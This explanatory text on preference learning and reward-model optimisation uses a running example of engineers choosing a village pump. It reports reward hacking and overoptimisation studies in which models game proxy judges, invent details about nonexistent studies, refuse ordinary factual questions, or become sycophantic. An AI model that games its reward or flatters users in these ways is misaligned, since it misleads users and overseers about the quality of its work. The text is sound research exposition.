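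The choice of pairs also affects how much the model can learn. If engineers never compare a conventional pump with an unusual one, their answers can't show how much they value conventionality itself. Pukdee and colleagues call this property of the data "connectivity". They trained reward models on four sets of 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and tested them all on general questions. Models trained on the two safety-focused sets, which had low connectivity to the test questions, were right 74% and 75% of the time, compared with 78% and 82% for models trained on the other two sets. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so the figures measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

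People could rate each pump instead of comparing two. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, examined whether a program should learn from the ratings directly or from the differences between them. Suppose an engineer takes two points off every pump in villages with bad roads. The deduction cancels out when the program subtracts one pump's rating from another's in the same village. Lee and colleagues proved that using differences removes this kind of error, but for weighted sums it can also make the estimates noisier, so neither method is always better. An engineer's preference for familiar pumps doesn't cancel out, because it raises pump B's rating more than pump A's.

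Comparisons give a program less information when it has to learn several objectives at once. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let experts say that they prefer one option, that two options are equally good, or that they can't compare them because each is better in a different way. Programs often discard this last kind of answer. The program in this study is given the number of objectives but no scores for them, and has to learn from the experts' answers how each objective depends on the options' features.

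Drago and colleagues proved that, if experts answer as the model assumes, even unlimited answers identify only the sum of the objectives, not the separate objectives. With two objectives, the answers don't determine which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would generally produce the same answers.

The program can still find the best option for the sum. It can also give the objectives slightly unequal weights and be sure of getting a Pareto-optimal option. For more unequal weights, the guarantee depends on the number of objectives:

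- With two objectives, any option the program finds is the best for some weighting of the true objectives, although it may miss other good options.
- With three, an option may fall short of the Pareto front by a limited amount.
- With four or more, there is no guarantee.

All of this assumes that the program has found the best fit to the answers. Drago and colleagues proved that any model that handles "can't compare" answers sensibly has a harder fitting problem, in which the program may get stuck on a poor solution. Their upper bound on the resulting error grows with the share of "can't compare" answers. A team can avoid much of this difficulty by naming its criteria and scoring the candidates on them, because the program then has to learn only the weights.

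### When people disagree for reasons the model cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's training data. They imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would lead the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users would benefit slightly, but poorer students might not learn how they could afford college.

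The same thing could happen with the pumps. Suppose eight out of ten engineers work where groundwater is shallow, and they value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. The other two work where it is deep. B can't reach the water there, so they value A at 1 and B at 0. A has a higher average value than B (0.60 versus 0.48), but eight out of ten engineers pick B, so the Bradley–Terry model scores B higher.

With more than two candidates, fitting a single score amounts to holding a vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a model that can give each candidate any score will rank them by Borda count, which orders candidates by the average share of comparisons they win against the others. For example, if three engineers rank the pumps A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, pump B gets the highest score even though three of the five engineers prefer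 A.

| Pump | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins, even though most of the engineers prefer A to both other pumps. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. A team could therefore favour B, even by accident, by adding pumps that everyone considers slightly worse than B but that B's supporters still prefer to A.

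People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's three supporters claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win.

Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme preferences than averaging does, which hurts the engineers with deep groundwater but limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands. Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that Borda count produces the same ranking as average values if the disagreement is random noise that affects every candidate in the same way. But no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, because when two engineers out of ten pick A, their choices look the same whether they care slightly or enormously.

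Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each candidate a range of possible scores instead of one. One version learns an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each candidate and predicts that people will choose *a* over *b* with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. Another version learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. The researchers also calculate *r*², the share of the variation in scores that the visible features explain. A low *r*² suggests that something hidden is affecting people's choices.

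To test this, the researchers mixed the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without marking which was which. In the version with averages and standard deviations, *r*² was 0.53 for the mixed data, 0.89 for helpfulness alone, and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, so the method had detected the hidden difference. They then tried scoring each answer cautiously, by the bottom 1% of its range.

| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
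|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities of fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores did not reduce the jailbreak problem by itself. Both versions did worse than a single score until the researchers scored answers cautiously. The test also covered only reward models, and the researchers did not use them to train a chatbot.

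The method can detect a hidden influence only if that influence makes people's choices inconsistent. If every engineer overrates familiar pumps to the same degree, their choices will agree, so *r*² will not reveal the bias, and the shared prejudice can look like a well-measured preference.

Later researchers have tried to learn more about the disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough quality labels, because comparisons alone can't fully determine the averages and standard deviations. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a set of reward functions that reproduces the split in people's opinions. If 80% of engineers prefer B to A, 80% of the functions should score B higher. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns the main ways in which people's preferences differ, without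 needing to know who gave which answer.

If a team can record the context, the program can use it directly. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) describes a method that predicts the spread of preferences from known circumstances. In tests on an assignment problem, it reproduced choices in new circumstances more accurately than four other methods. *AllotNet* (2026) applies a similar idea to humanitarian aid. Its model learns several sets of weights and uses recorded facts to determine how much each set counts, though the test population was synthetic.

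These methods can describe disagreement, but they can't determine whose preferences should count, a question that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also raises. For the pumps, recording the groundwater depth with each answer would avoid much of the conflict. The program could then recommend A where the water is deep and B where it is shallow.

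## Proxy failure and how it differs from entrenchment

The objective only approximates what makes a good pump, whether a team sets its weights by hand or learns them from choices. Proxy failure occurs when the search returns a pump with an excellent score that the engineers reject as soon as they inspect it. In entrenchment, they inspect the winning pump and approve of it because their judgment contains the same error as the objective.

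### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for almost any case where a measure stops working because people made it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

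| Variant | What goes wrong | Case from the pump search |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score | The winning prototype owes part of its efficiency score to a lucky reading |
| Extremal | The search reaches designs for which the usual link between score and goal breaks down | Extreme efficiency needs such a tight piston that sand jams it |
| Causal | Somebody raises the score in a way that does nothing for the goal | A familiar-looking housing raises the conventionality score but brings no spare parts |
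| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims takes advantage of the score | A manufacturer tunes a pump to the test bench to win the contract |

Extremal failures have two sources. The team may have fitted too simple a formula to data from ordinary pumps, such as a straight line where the true relationship curves. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when sand starts to jam the piston.

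Causal failures can happen even if the team has its facts right. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner starts with an accurate model of wind speeds, then builds so many windmills that they change the wind. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example of adversarial failure. The authorities in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

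*Embedded Agency* (2019) says that regressional failure seems the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayes' theorem gives the size of the correction, while extremal failures may come with little or no warning. Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional failure can't be avoided. Both are right, because a team can predict how far the top-scoring option will fall short of its score, but only a perfect measure would eliminate the shortfall.

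### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose a search ranks pumps by approval, and

approval = true value + bias.

True value and bias are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The search returns a pump with an approval of 3, about what the best of 40 designs would get. Because true value and bias have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of that approval, so the pump's expected true value is 1.5.

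Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula. With means of zero, it is

expected true value = approval × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(bias)).

If the bias had a quarter of the true value's variance, the expected true value would be 2.4, and if it had four times the variance, 0.6. When the two variances are equal, the chance that the pump's true value is 3 or more is about 2%.

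The bias averages zero over all designs, so it doesn't favour pumps in general. The gap appears because the search picks the design with the highest score, and designs with a large positive bias are more likely to win. If every score is equally unreliable, the correction halves them all and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the team should still build the top pump but expect less from it. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a pump with an approval of 2 and a bias variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 1.6, which beats a pump whose less reliable score is corrected to 1.5.

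With normal distributions, stronger selection always raises the expected true value, though by less than it raises the score. This may not hold for other distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution). They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the score further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

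Rare, large errors can also do harm in the pump search. Suppose the scores are accurate except that one design in a thousand gets 10 points too many. A search through 100 designs will usually include none of these and return a pump worth about 2.5. A search through 10,000 will include about ten and return the best of them, which is worth only about 1.5, so the village gets a worse pump because the team searched more designs.

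The calculation also assumes that bias and true value are independent. If they aren't, the answer depends on their covariance as well.

### What happens when people inspect the winner

The figure of 1.5 is the same wherever the bias comes from, but the source decides which failure the team has.

Suppose a program predicts how a panel of engineers would score each design, and the panel's judgement is correct. All of the bias in the program's scores is then prediction error. The program gives the winning design 3, but the panel inspects it, gives it 1.5, and may well reject it for a pump it likes better. This is proxy failure, and the panel can detect it by inspecting the design in the workshop.

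Suppose the program predicts the panel's scores perfectly, but the panel overrates some designs because they look familiar. The panel inspects the winning pump twice and gives it the predicted score of 3 both times. The team will learn that the pump is worth 1.5 only if the team measures outcomes, such as the pumps' record after five years.

Proxy failure and entrenchment occur together whenever a program learns imperfectly from people who share a prejudice. Suppose the program's score for a pump is the sum of the pump's true value, the panel's bias and the program's prediction error, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. If the winning pump scores 3, each component contributes 1 point on average. The panel would then rate the pump 2, and its true value would be 1. The program's prediction error adds 1 point through proxy failure, and the panel's bias adds 1 point that the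 search entrenches.

| | Score in the search | Panel's score on inspection | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy failure | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Entrenchment | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A team can easily mistake the mixed case for simple proxy failure. It sees the score drop from 3 to 2 on inspection, collects more comparisons and retrains the program until the predictions match the panel's scores. This helps, because a pump with a score of 3 is now worth 1.5 on average instead of 1. But the panel now agrees with every score, which leaves no reason to look for the remaining error.

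Not every mistake by the panel leads to entrenchment. A second look will probably correct a slip caused by fatigue, as it would a program's error. People may also approve of something because they can't see what is wrong with it. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that, after training on human feedback, only appeared to grasp a ball. A better view would presumably have changed the minds of the people who approved of it, because their mistake did not come from prejudice. Engineers who overrate familiar pumps, however, can examine pump B from every side and still prefer it.

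Entrenchment develops when the search keeps returning pumps the panel likes and the panel treats its own approval as evidence that the objective was right, so a single overrated pump does not amount to entrenchment.

### When the objective leaves something out

Many proxy failures occur because the objective omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values *L* attributes of the world but can put only some of them into the objective. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

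Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and variety is costly to measure.

Suppose, with invented starting values, that the site scores 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for variety and well-being, for a total of 16. An optimiser that shifts resources evenly will eventually bring all four to 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But the objective still rewards more revenue and engagement, so the optimiser continues until each is about 7.1 and the other two have fallen to 0, the lowest value allowed here. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

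Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of decline is certain under two conditions:

- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to cause serious harm before it reaches its minimum.

Under these conditions, any fixed objective that omits at least one attribute will eventually push total value below any level the person names, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Choosing different attributes or a different optimiser doesn't prevent this. The theorem concerns the long run, though, and the website did improve at first. The damage is also limited in many ordinary searches because the omitted attribute has a lowest possible level. A pump's ease of use, for example, can't fall below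 the point where nobody can work the handle, though that would still leave the village without water.

Their main remedy is to update the objective as the world changes. At each update, the person includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most value for a given amount of resources. At the start of the website example, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as the other two attributes, so the designer's objective is the right one. Once all four scores reach 5, the designer should stop optimizing that objective or change it.

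This remedy requires the optimiser to move slowly compared with the updates and not to waste resources, which means it may lower an omitted attribute only when doing so helps raise an included one. Without the second condition, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the optimiser off immediately. Even when both conditions hold, the guaranteed improvement can stop before the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updates can lead to that state if the optimiser also holds every omitted attribute constant, but they accept that this is difficult when there are many omitted attributes and some are unknown.

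The remedy also relies on the person's preferences being right, because the model has no other standard of value. Suppose the engineers start with an objective that rewards only efficiency, and the search returns A. They dislike its unusual look, decide that they left something out, and add conventionality. The search then returns B. In the model, this counts as a successful correction. But if their dislike was a prejudice, the village gets a pump that is a third less efficient, with no benefit in return.

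An objective can also reward something that people value only because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines an agent that can either pursue a final goal or stay at a stepping stone towards it. Suppose the goal is worth 100, but the agent can reach it only once every 50 steps, for an average of 2 per step. If the proxy gives 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward, for each step spent at the stepping stone, the agent earns more by staying there and never reaches the goal.

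Conventionality is a stepping stone of this kind if the engineers want it mainly because conventional pumps are easier to repair. However, the result applies to agents that act over many steps, not to a single choice made by weighted sum, where a small weight on conventionality can reduce efficiency only slightly.

### Over-optimised reward models

Language models let researchers measure proxy failure as they increase the optimisation pressure. The proxy is usually a reward model, and researchers commonly optimise against it in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers more often.

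Paying people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much for Gao and colleagues, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. The gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to rise. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed

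gold gain = *d* (α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. The number α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast the losses catch up. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000.

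They attribute most of β to extremal failure, in which answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, but training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave hardly any benefit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent the problem.

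More recent work explains how far a given amount of data can take a search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence allowed from the original model. Past a certain point, allowing more divergence gains nothing without more comparisons, and the benefit of extra comparisons grows very slowly. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

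Aouad and colleagues derived this from a simplified model and tested the dependence on *M* using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. With the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than their exact form.

Two other studies from 2026 differ on whether the gold score falls or only stops rising. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using a weaker AI judge to score its answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one scored the model's answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

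Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. With half the criteria left out, the average late-training score on the science questions rose from 50.4% to 57.4%.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a plateau instead. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, but the gold score hardly fell. They attribute this to a penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour, and the gold score did fall slightly when they loosened the penalty. Yang and colleagues also used test questions unlike those in training, where a proxy is more likely to fail, so the two results are compatible.

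Chance errors alone probably don't explain what Wang and colleagues saw. In the calculation with normal distributions, bias accounts for half of the approval at every level of selection. But in one of their training runs, the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so the model apparently got better at producing what the proxy overvalued.

Wang and colleagues compared two reward models that did not check facts and were equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and language models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Language models trained against that one invented details much less often, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer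 instead. A proxy's accuracy on ordinary candidates is therefore a poor predictor of what a search using it will produce.

### Why a gold score can miss entrenchment

A gold score helps reveal proxy failure because it doesn't contain the proxy's own errors, but it can still contain the errors of the people whose judgements shaped both scores. If those people preferred answers that sounded familiar, a search could supply more such answers, and both scores would rise.

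In the mixed case of the pump example, the panel's score serves as the gold score, and it falls from 3 to 2 on inspection. A team that trusted the panel would conclude that a third of the search score was unearned, when the true figure is two-thirds.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't capture a second source of over-optimisation, the gap between people's labels and what people intend. Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model as the gold standard and left tests with human preferences to future work.

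Yang and colleagues designed their test to look for one score rising as the other fell, a signal that a fixed bias in either judge could neither create nor remove. This makes it a better test for proxy failure, since a judge that is always too strict won't cause a false alarm. It also means that the two scores could move together perfectly even if both judges shared a prejudice.

Adding judges helps only if they have different biases. Wang and colleagues checked their gold score against three AI judges from other model families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of pairs. This agreement is good evidence that the score doesn't reflect one model's quirks, but all of these judges may have learned the same human tastes in training. The questions about nonexistent towns are a stronger check, because the judges' preferences don't affect whether a town exists.

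*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how much an outcome measure can add to a measure of style. Training made a legal reasoning model's answers longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Lawyers who judged the answers by their style might have approved, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

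### Treating the objective as evidence

Inverse reward design tries to prevent proxy failure by treating the stated objective as evidence of what the designer intended. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose an objective because it works well in the situations they have in mind. In symbols,

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(*c* × *V*),

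where *V* is the average true value of what the stated objective produces in those situations, and *c* is higher for a more reliable designer. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible true objective.

Suppose the engineers gave corrosion no weight in their objective and tested it only in villages with neutral groundwater, where the search picked good pumps. Nothing corroded in the tests, so this result is equally likely whether the true objective ignores corrosion or penalises it heavily. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the tests, they are still equally likely afterwards.

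The search is then used for a village with acidic groundwater. A steel pump is worth 0.8 if corrosion doesn't matter and 0.1 if it does, while a plastic one is worth 0.6 either way. A literal search selects the steel pump. A cautious search either compares the worst cases, 0.1 and 0.6, and selects the plastic pump, or requests the engineers' input on corrosion.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot crossing a map. The designer's objective rewarded reaching a target and staying off grass but didn't cover lava, which appeared only on the test maps. Robots that followed the objective literally often crossed the lava, while those that used inverse reward design with cautious planning largely avoided it. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first sorted the terrain into the types the designer knew. The program could mistake lava for a target,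 which misled the literal robots. Inverse reward design had to use the program's labels instead of the raw readings, which made it harder to find the objectives that fitted and to estimate their uncertainty. The researchers wrote the objectives themselves, so the experiment didn't test the mistakes real designers make.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot's caution makes it avoid unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar dangers, and they expect that asking the designer further questions will be important. Their method also needs to start with a range of possible objectives that includes something close to the true one. It treats designers' errors as independent of one another, and they leave systematic bias to future work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes that the designer's objective works approximately as intended in the training environment.

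That assumption makes the method unsuitable for correcting a prejudice. If the engineers give conventionality a weight of 0.5 because they like familiar pumps, the search returns B in every test and they are pleased with it. Inverse reward design would correctly infer that they intended to reward conventionality, and they would confirm this if asked. Cautious planning could even strengthen the prejudice. The engineers did not have pumps like A in mind when they wrote the objective, so the search would have a second reason to avoid A.

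## How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Even if the engineers' prejudice in favour of familiar pumps is slight, it can go undetected by inspection, and the search can make its effects much larger. Suppose people choose the more familiar of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A language model that learns from their choices could end up giving the familiar answer 88% of the time.

### When a trait becomes more common

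Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the model they started with, the base model. The training looks for the answer probabilities that maximise

average reward − λ × divergence from the base model,

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure used earlier. A small penalty λ lets the reward change the model a great deal, so 1/λ measures the optimisation pressure. If the base model gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), the best solution gives it with probability

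*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/λ) / *Z*,

where *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward. *Z* is the average of e^(*r*/λ) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out when training makes a trait more common. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let *g*(*y*) be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The derivation takes three steps, with all averages taken over the base model's answers:

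1. The trait's share after training is the average of *g* × e^(*r*/λ), divided by *Z*.
2. Its share before training is the average of *g*. Subtracting this leaves [average of *g* × e^(*r*/λ) − (average of *g*) × (average of e^(*r*/λ))] / *Z*.
3. The part in square brackets is the definition of a covariance, so

change in the trait's share = Cov(*g*, e^(*r*/λ)) / *Z*.

Because *Z* is always positive, training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait covaries positively with the exponentially weighted reward across the base model's answers.

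Suppose half of a model's answers are familiar and receive a reward of 1.2, and the other half are unfamiliar and receive 1.0. At a pressure of 1, the exponential weights are 3.32 and 2.72, with an average of 3.02. The covariance between familiarity and weight is 0.25 × (3.32 − 2.72) = 0.15. Dividing this by 3.02 shows that the share of familiar answers rises by 5 percentage points, from 50% to 55%.

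| Pressure (1/λ) | Familiar answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

The reward gap is 0.2 in every row. Only the pressure changes.

When the pressure is weak, the change in a trait's share is roughly the pressure times the covariance of the trait with the reward, so comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough. When the pressure is strong, the highest rewards in each group matter most. Suppose every familiar answer gets a reward of 1, while 95% of unfamiliar answers get 0 and the other 5% get 3. Familiar answers have the higher average, and at a pressure of 1 their share rises from 50% to 58%. At a pressure of 2 it falls to 26%, because the few unfamiliar answers with a reward of 3 now make up most of the results. A stronger search can therefore reverse the effect of a bias if some unfamiliar answers score much better. It can also favour a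 bad trait that scores worse on average, if a few answers with that trait score extremely well.

The effect also depends on how often the base model already shows the trait. If nearly all or nearly none of its answers have the trait, the covariance is small, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident base model is largely unaffected. That conclusion holds better at low pressure than at high pressure. With the same reward gap of 0.2, a trait found in 1% of answers rises to 1.2% at a pressure of 1 but to about 7% at a pressure of 10.

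The formula describes training that reaches the best possible solution, which real training only approximates.

### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-*N* sampling has a similar formula. Let *U* be the share of the base model's answers whose reward is no higher than that of a given answer. Then

change in the trait's share = *N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N* − 1)).

*U* depends only on how the answers rank, so the size of the reward gap does not matter. This formula assumes that no two answers have exactly the same reward, so with only two reward values it is easier to count directly. The search returns an unfamiliar answer only if all *N* draws are unfamiliar, so the familiar share is 1 − 0.5^*N*. That is 75% for two draws and 99.9% for ten, whether familiar answers earn 0.2 more or 0.0002 more.

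Real answers differ in many ways besides familiarity, which slows the effect. Suppose rewards within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and familiar answers still earn 0.2 more on average.

| Answers drawn | Familiar share if only familiarity affects the reward | Familiar share if rewards also vary within each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 53% |
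| 10 | 99.9% | 58% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 66% |

A small bias therefore does the most damage among candidates that are otherwise about equally good. For the pump team, this might happen at the end of a long search, when all the remaining designs are efficient and differ only in how well they suit the engineers' taste.

### How raters' agreeableness becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. If a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does, a sycophantic model answers yes.

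Shapira and colleagues traced this tendency back to the people who compare answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two groups. If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them, the average gap is

average of ln(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)).

If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every such pair, this is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Starting from an even split, a model trained at a pressure of 1 would agree 55% of the time, matching the raters' preference. At a pressure of 10, it would agree 88% of the time.

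Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, beats it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. Winning most comparisons can also fail to produce a higher reward when raters' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, though a rater bias that is large compared with the model's errors still produces a reward gap in the same direction.

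Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and think the answer is true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person's misconception then affects both. If so, developers could reduce it by having someone else do the rating, but this remains untested. Either way, the bias is towards whatever the user believes. If raters reward agreement on both sides of a political question, the model would learn to confirm opposite views, and a check for a lean towards one side could miss the bias.

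To measure how common the reward gap is, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first, then scored them all with three public reward models. The answers written to support the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters was about as likely to score these answers higher as one with 0.4 billion.

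The researchers then used best-of-*N* sampling on answers from another language model. Drawing more answers made the model more sycophantic when the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic when it favoured correction. This is good evidence that the direction of the reward gap determines whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy. The figure of 30% to 40% is less certain, because the two sets of instructions also produced answers in different styles. The reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher for their encouraging tone, and the researchers did not control for length or tone.

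### The smallest correction that stops the rise

Developers could remove the effect by ignoring the reward, but they would lose everything else it teaches. Shapira and colleagues instead looked for the trained model closest to the usual one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base model does. They proved that there is only one. Developers can obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

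correction = λ × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀), or zero if that is negative.

Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(*r*/λ) among agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the average among the others.

If agreeing answers earn 1.2 and correcting answers earn 1.0, a reward correction of 0.2 keeps the model's original 50–50 split at any pressure. If rewards vary within the groups, the correction depends on the pressure. In the earlier case of rare, excellent answers, with agreement in place of familiarity, the correction is 0.33 at a pressure of 1, well below the average gap of 0.85. It is zero at a pressure of 2, where training already reduces agreement.

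The correction does not change how the reward ranks answers within the group that agree with the user, or within the group that correct the user. It also leaves the base model's sycophancy in place, so a base model that endorses half of its users' false beliefs will still endorse half of them after training.

A separate correction for every question would take too many resources, so developers would probably apply the same correction to all of them. This keeps average agreement from rising, although agreement may still rise on some questions and fall on others. Developers also need a program that detects agreement, which is hard to spot when an answer endorses a belief only by mentioning some points and leaving out others. Training against an imperfect detector can teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

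The evidence that the remedy works is incomplete. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-*N* sampling less sycophantic. The main reason to prefer the smallest correction is that it is supposed to preserve more of the other benefits of training than a cruder penalty would, but neither that work nor Shapira and colleagues' experiments tested this.

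Applying the correction also requires knowing which beliefs are false, which is possible for questions with known answers. It is harder for the pump team, which would have to know how much of the engineers' preference for conventional pumps is unjustified. If some of that preference reflects the supply of spare parts, subtracting all of it would remove a real requirement along with the prejudice.

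### Familiarity as part of the reward

People may also favour familiar answers when no one's belief is at stake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily read text as truer and better. They model the reward as

*r*(*y*) = true value of *y* + *b* × ln *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is again the base model's probability for the answer. A base model learns from an enormous amount of text, so the answers it finds probable are roughly the ones people would find familiar. If *b* is positive, the more familiar of two equally good answers earns the higher reward.

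Shapira and colleagues use β for the optimisation pressure, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the penalty for leaving the base model, so a β of 10 means strong optimisation in the first paper and weak optimisation in the second. Shapira and colleagues also use λ for their correction, but here λ always means the penalty.

Putting the biased reward into the formula for the trained model gives

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × e^((true value + *b* ln *p*(*y*))/λ)

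= *p*(*y*)^(1 + *b*/λ) × e^(true value/λ).

The second line follows because e^((*b*/λ) ln *p*) equals *p*^(*b*/λ). Without the bias, the exponent on *p* is 1, and equally good answers keep their original proportions. Any positive *b* raises the exponent above 1, which moves probability towards the answers that were already most common.

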